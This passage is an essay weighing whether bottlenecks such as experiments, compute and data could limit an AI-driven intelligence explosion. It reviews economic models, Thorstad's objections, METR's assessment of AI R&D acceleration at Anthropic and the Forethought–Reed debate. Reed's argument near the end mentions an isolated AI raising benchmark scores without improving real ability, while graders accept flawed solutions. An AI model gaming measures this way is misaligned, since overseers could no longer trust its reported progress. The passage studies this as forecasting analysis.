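With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much thinking brings most of the possible gain, and no amount of thinking could more than double the pace. The last column allows for better thinking as well as more of it. If researchers choose experiments and learn from the results well enough to get three times as much from each one, the effect is the same as tripling *K*. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress then becomes six times as fast instead of twice as fast. At an elasticity of 2, the improvement hardly matters because thinking has already replaced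 most of the experiments.

Sceptics therefore have to assume both that the elasticity is well below 1 and that better thinking does little to raise the yield of each experiment. If either assumption is false, the optimists could be right. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold speedup would require each experiment to yield five times as much, which is like completing the hundred-day project with a fifth of the experiments.

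Sceptics need to show more than an elasticity below 1, the range in which economists call two inputs complements. At 0.8, a thousandfold increase in thinking would still make progress about 8 times as fast, and at 0.9 about 17 times. The elasticity is very hard to measure, and small differences in it can change a forecast from modest to dramatic.

### Weak links

In a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, production consists of many tasks that are complements, and machines gradually take over more of them. As the automated tasks become cheap, the tasks that improve slowly account for a growing share of the total cost. In the long run, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Farmers in rich countries, for example, have become so productive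 that food takes up only a small share of spending, so further progress in farming adds little to growth.

If even a few essential tasks remain slow, rapid progress in all the others can't sustain explosive growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives it as the reason Aghion et al. treat full automation as the condition for such growth.

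More recently, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have studied the slow tasks as "weak links", as in a chain. They expect automation to speed up growth only gradually, because output still depends on tasks that people do. To see how strong this limit can be, suppose thinking accounts for a third of the value of everything an economy produces, and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and everything else is 0.5. Unlimited thinking would then raise output by only half (1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5).

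That calculation leaves out inventions, the main thing optimists expect from AI. If unlimited thinking led to better machines, the other two-thirds of the economy would also become more productive. Jones and his co-authors include research in their models, but they assume research has weak links of its own.

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply the idea directly to intelligence. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which helps the physical sector act well. In their model, the returns to intelligence saturate no matter how fast AI improves, meaning that each further improvement adds less and output approaches a ceiling set by the physical sector.

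Saturation follows from their assumption that the two sectors are complements, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. The ceiling can also rise, because an AI that designed better robots or cheaper laboratory equipment would enlarge the physical sector. How quickly it could do so is much the same question Amodei faced about finding ways around the other limits.

People can also loosen a weak link by moving to it. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks in unlimited amounts, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. If the researchers stayed where they were, research output could at most double. If they all moved to the other half, each remaining task would get twice as many people, and output could rise up to fourfold. In Tadepalli's version of the model, the limit is

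(1 − *a*)<sup>−1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do and *σ* is the elasticity. With 90% of the tasks automated, output could rise a hundredfold. So a few remaining human tasks need not prevent an enormous speedup, as long as they are tasks that more people can help with. Chemists with time on their hands can run more reactions if they have the equipment, but they can't make a mouse colony breed faster.

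### Borrowed numbers

All these forecasts depend on the elasticity, and there seems to be no direct estimate of it for science as a whole. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth generally use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which draw on estimates of how easily firms across the economy replace workers with capital. His own figure of 0.61 comes from a growth model by the research group Epoch AI. Estimates of how easily a factory can replace a welder with a robot are very weak evidence of how easily a biologist can replace an experiment with thought.

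People who expect an intelligence explosion also borrow numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5. With those values, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies research effort by 126 (1,000<sup>0.7</sup>) rather than 32. The weight comes from American statistics in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development.

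But those wages also pay technicians to feed animals and run machines, so 70% probably overstates the share spent on thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that human labour and thinking differ, but replies that AI could also take over some of the work now counted as non-labour spending. A more basic problem is that the share of spending in one period doesn't reveal the elasticity. A laboratory that spends 70% of its budget on staff might be able to replace most of its experiments with thought, or none of them.

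### When the experiments are computations

After mathematics, AI research should be the easiest field to speed up with more thinking, because its experiments are computations. Researchers test an idea by training or running a model, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. They do need chips, and whether a shortage of chips would stop a software intelligence explosion depends largely on how well more thinking can substitute for computing power.

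Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with figures on wages, staff numbers and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to staff over that period, so the companies' response should show how willing they were to substitute one for the other. They used about 2.6% more computing per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. That is high enough for thinking to replace a great deal of computing.

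Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, counting experiments instead of raw computing power. They reasoned that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest models, so each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding computing power achieves nothing.

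Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate could hardly have shown companies substituting staff for such experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently.

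That change matters because an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line in their model. Above 1, AI researchers who improve their own software can set off an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, provided new ideas don't become too hard to find. Below 1, the stock of chips caps total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one so much easier to find that research effort didn't have to grow. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. But the cap can be very high, so AI progress might still become many times faster before research effort reaches it.

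Yudkowsky offered guesses about the same question in his MIRI reply to Chollet, who had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If AI researchers' minds ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, he thought they would have to choose smaller experiments but might make progress 50 times as fast. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold.

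If the second factor is exactly five, both guesses fit the model above with an elasticity of about 0.88 and a weight of about two-thirds on thinking. So even with Yudkowsky's numbers, thinking and computing are complements, though barely. He gives no data for these numbers, and they concern faster minds rather than more intelligent ones. But they illustrate that a 95% loss from bottlenecks could still leave a fiftyfold speedup.

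### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely even if AI can improve itself, for reasons set out in Harris's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. One is that the easiest improvements come first, as the falling productivity of chip research suggests. Another is that AI depends on many components, such as search, computation and storage, and any one that is hard to improve could hold back the rest. He also expects physical and financial limits to tighten over time.

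Thorstad points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but he doesn't think computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

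Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, as it did with transistors and doublings. On the usual chess scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so the odds rise exponentially when the rating rises steadily. Nobody has a natural unit for intelligence that would settle which scale is right. The comparison also concerns hardware, while a software intelligence explosion relies on better algorithms.

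Thorstad also criticizes others' reasons for expecting an explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability let him design a computer when an average person could have designed hardly anything. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the thesis held at one point, whereas an explosion requires it to hold throughout. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design the first computer. He also points out that the effort put into doubling hardware had grown enormously, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom had assumed it was roughly constant.

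These replies weaken the arguments they address, but an explosion would still matter if returns stayed high only until AI was far more capable than people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar point in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They accept that obstacles usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows at what point growth in AI research will level off.

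Genewein and colleagues also estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, companies spend 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms need only a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply effective computing by about 11 a year. In a software intelligence explosion, with the stock of chips held fixed, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and researchers achieved that gain while their supply of chips was growing.

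### Returns to research on a knife-edge

Tadepalli examines whether better algorithms alone could sustain an explosion. In his model, AI has to improve in two ways. It must learn to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow progress. It must also do more work with each chip, because otherwise developers would spread the same amount of AI work over more and more tasks.

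For both kinds of improvement, he compares the gain with the research effort that produced it. Suppose researchers double their total effort and AI becomes three times as efficient. The company can then run three times as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If efficiency rose by only 50%, it would take longer. An explosion therefore requires a return above 1, where the return is the number of doublings gained for each doubling of effort.

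| Kind of improvement | Best estimate of the return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a larger share of tasks | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Doing more work per chip | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The figure for work per chip is barely high enough for an explosion. It is the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). But published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli drew all the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion.

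The model also counts only the chips that run the AI researchers, leaving out the computing needed for their experiments. The 49% is therefore how often thinking could accelerate itself if experiments were never the bottleneck, an assumption the sceptics dispute. Adding a limited supply of experiments to the model could only make an explosion harder to sustain.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published better evidence in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data that AI companies normally keep secret. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

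METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

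The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. The finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead matters most here, but it is the hardest to evaluate because outsiders can't check the most important reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, and Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

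Even a reliable estimate would not separate the effect of raw intelligence from the effects of speed, number of copies and stored knowledge. Still, the doubling suggests that the supply of research labour was limiting progress at Anthropic to a considerable extent, because a large increase in labour would have changed little if chips had been the only bottleneck.

Part of the acceleration may have come from more experiments, however. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for them to use. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

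labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

In this model, doubling the pace with unchanged computing takes 3.5 times as much labour (2<sup>1/0.55</sup>). If computing also doubles, twice as much labour is enough. After allowing for growth in computing, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because the training compute that companies use to build their main models is separate from the research compute they use to test ideas.

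The disagreement is partly about how to divide credit between AI and the extra chips, since AI's help may have made the chips worth buying. But it matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips doesn't increase. With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed computing power, ten times as much research labour would make progress only 3.5 times as fast.

Better judgment would get more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts on AI research problems using less than half the experimental computing (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency in using computing has risen much faster since December 2025, but the improvement in their final scores relative to the experts has not sped up.

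Some readers of METR's assessment expect the acceleration to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. One estimated doubling isn't enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound. The pace could double again as AI takes over more of the work, or level off once researchers have more ideas than chips to test them.

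### From AI research to everything else

AI developers could also run short of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes two shortages that would arise once AI systems did most of the research. First, developers now improve training data largely by collecting what skilled people know, but an AI above the human level would need better examples than any person could provide. Second, AI systems would invent techniques that nobody had written about. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials and programs. Future systems would learn much less about a new design from a handful of their own papers.

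Forethought would be surprised if these shortages made an explosion take more than twice as long. Its argument that progress would still accelerate only works if the shortages lengthen every step by about the same proportion. That is plausible for new techniques, which always have few tutorials at first, but less obvious for data quality, because better examples may become harder to produce and check as AI gets further beyond people.

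Forethought concedes that limited computing power could block an intelligence explosion. Some improvements to algorithms work only when developers also train larger models on more data. If algorithms improved only half as fast when training compute stayed fixed, the return to research would also halve. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would then fall to about 0.54, well below the threshold.

An explosion in AI research might also do little for other fields. Four months before Forethought's essay, Reed (May 2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at whatever they can practise, but that AI companies lack the data for them to practise most things. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their work, and because programs are text, that record contains the work itself. For most other jobs, the record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning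 from these to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games.

Reed argues that the common answer, that future AI will learn from far fewer examples, doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. He doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either, because an AI with no access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that one benchmark's automatic graders accept. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI might keep raising its scores without improving its real abilities.

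Forethought answers that methods of learning transfer between fields much better than particular skills do. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method of learning works for both. Evolution shaped human learning mainly for hunting and gathering, yet people can use it to learn string theory. An AI could therefore develop an efficient way of learning inside a data centre and then apply it elsewhere. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, an AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

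Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But developers already have many kinds of digital problem and some real ones, so they would have some basis for choosing a method. Both sides accept that an AI would need information from the real world. They disagree mainly about whether collecting it would take months or would require years of slow, expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

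Recordings of scientists could teach an AI only what people already know. Recordings of 1,000 biologists could teach it how to handle cells, interpret a faint band on a gel and recognise when an experiment has gone wrong, but not whether an untested drug prevents Alzheimer's disease.
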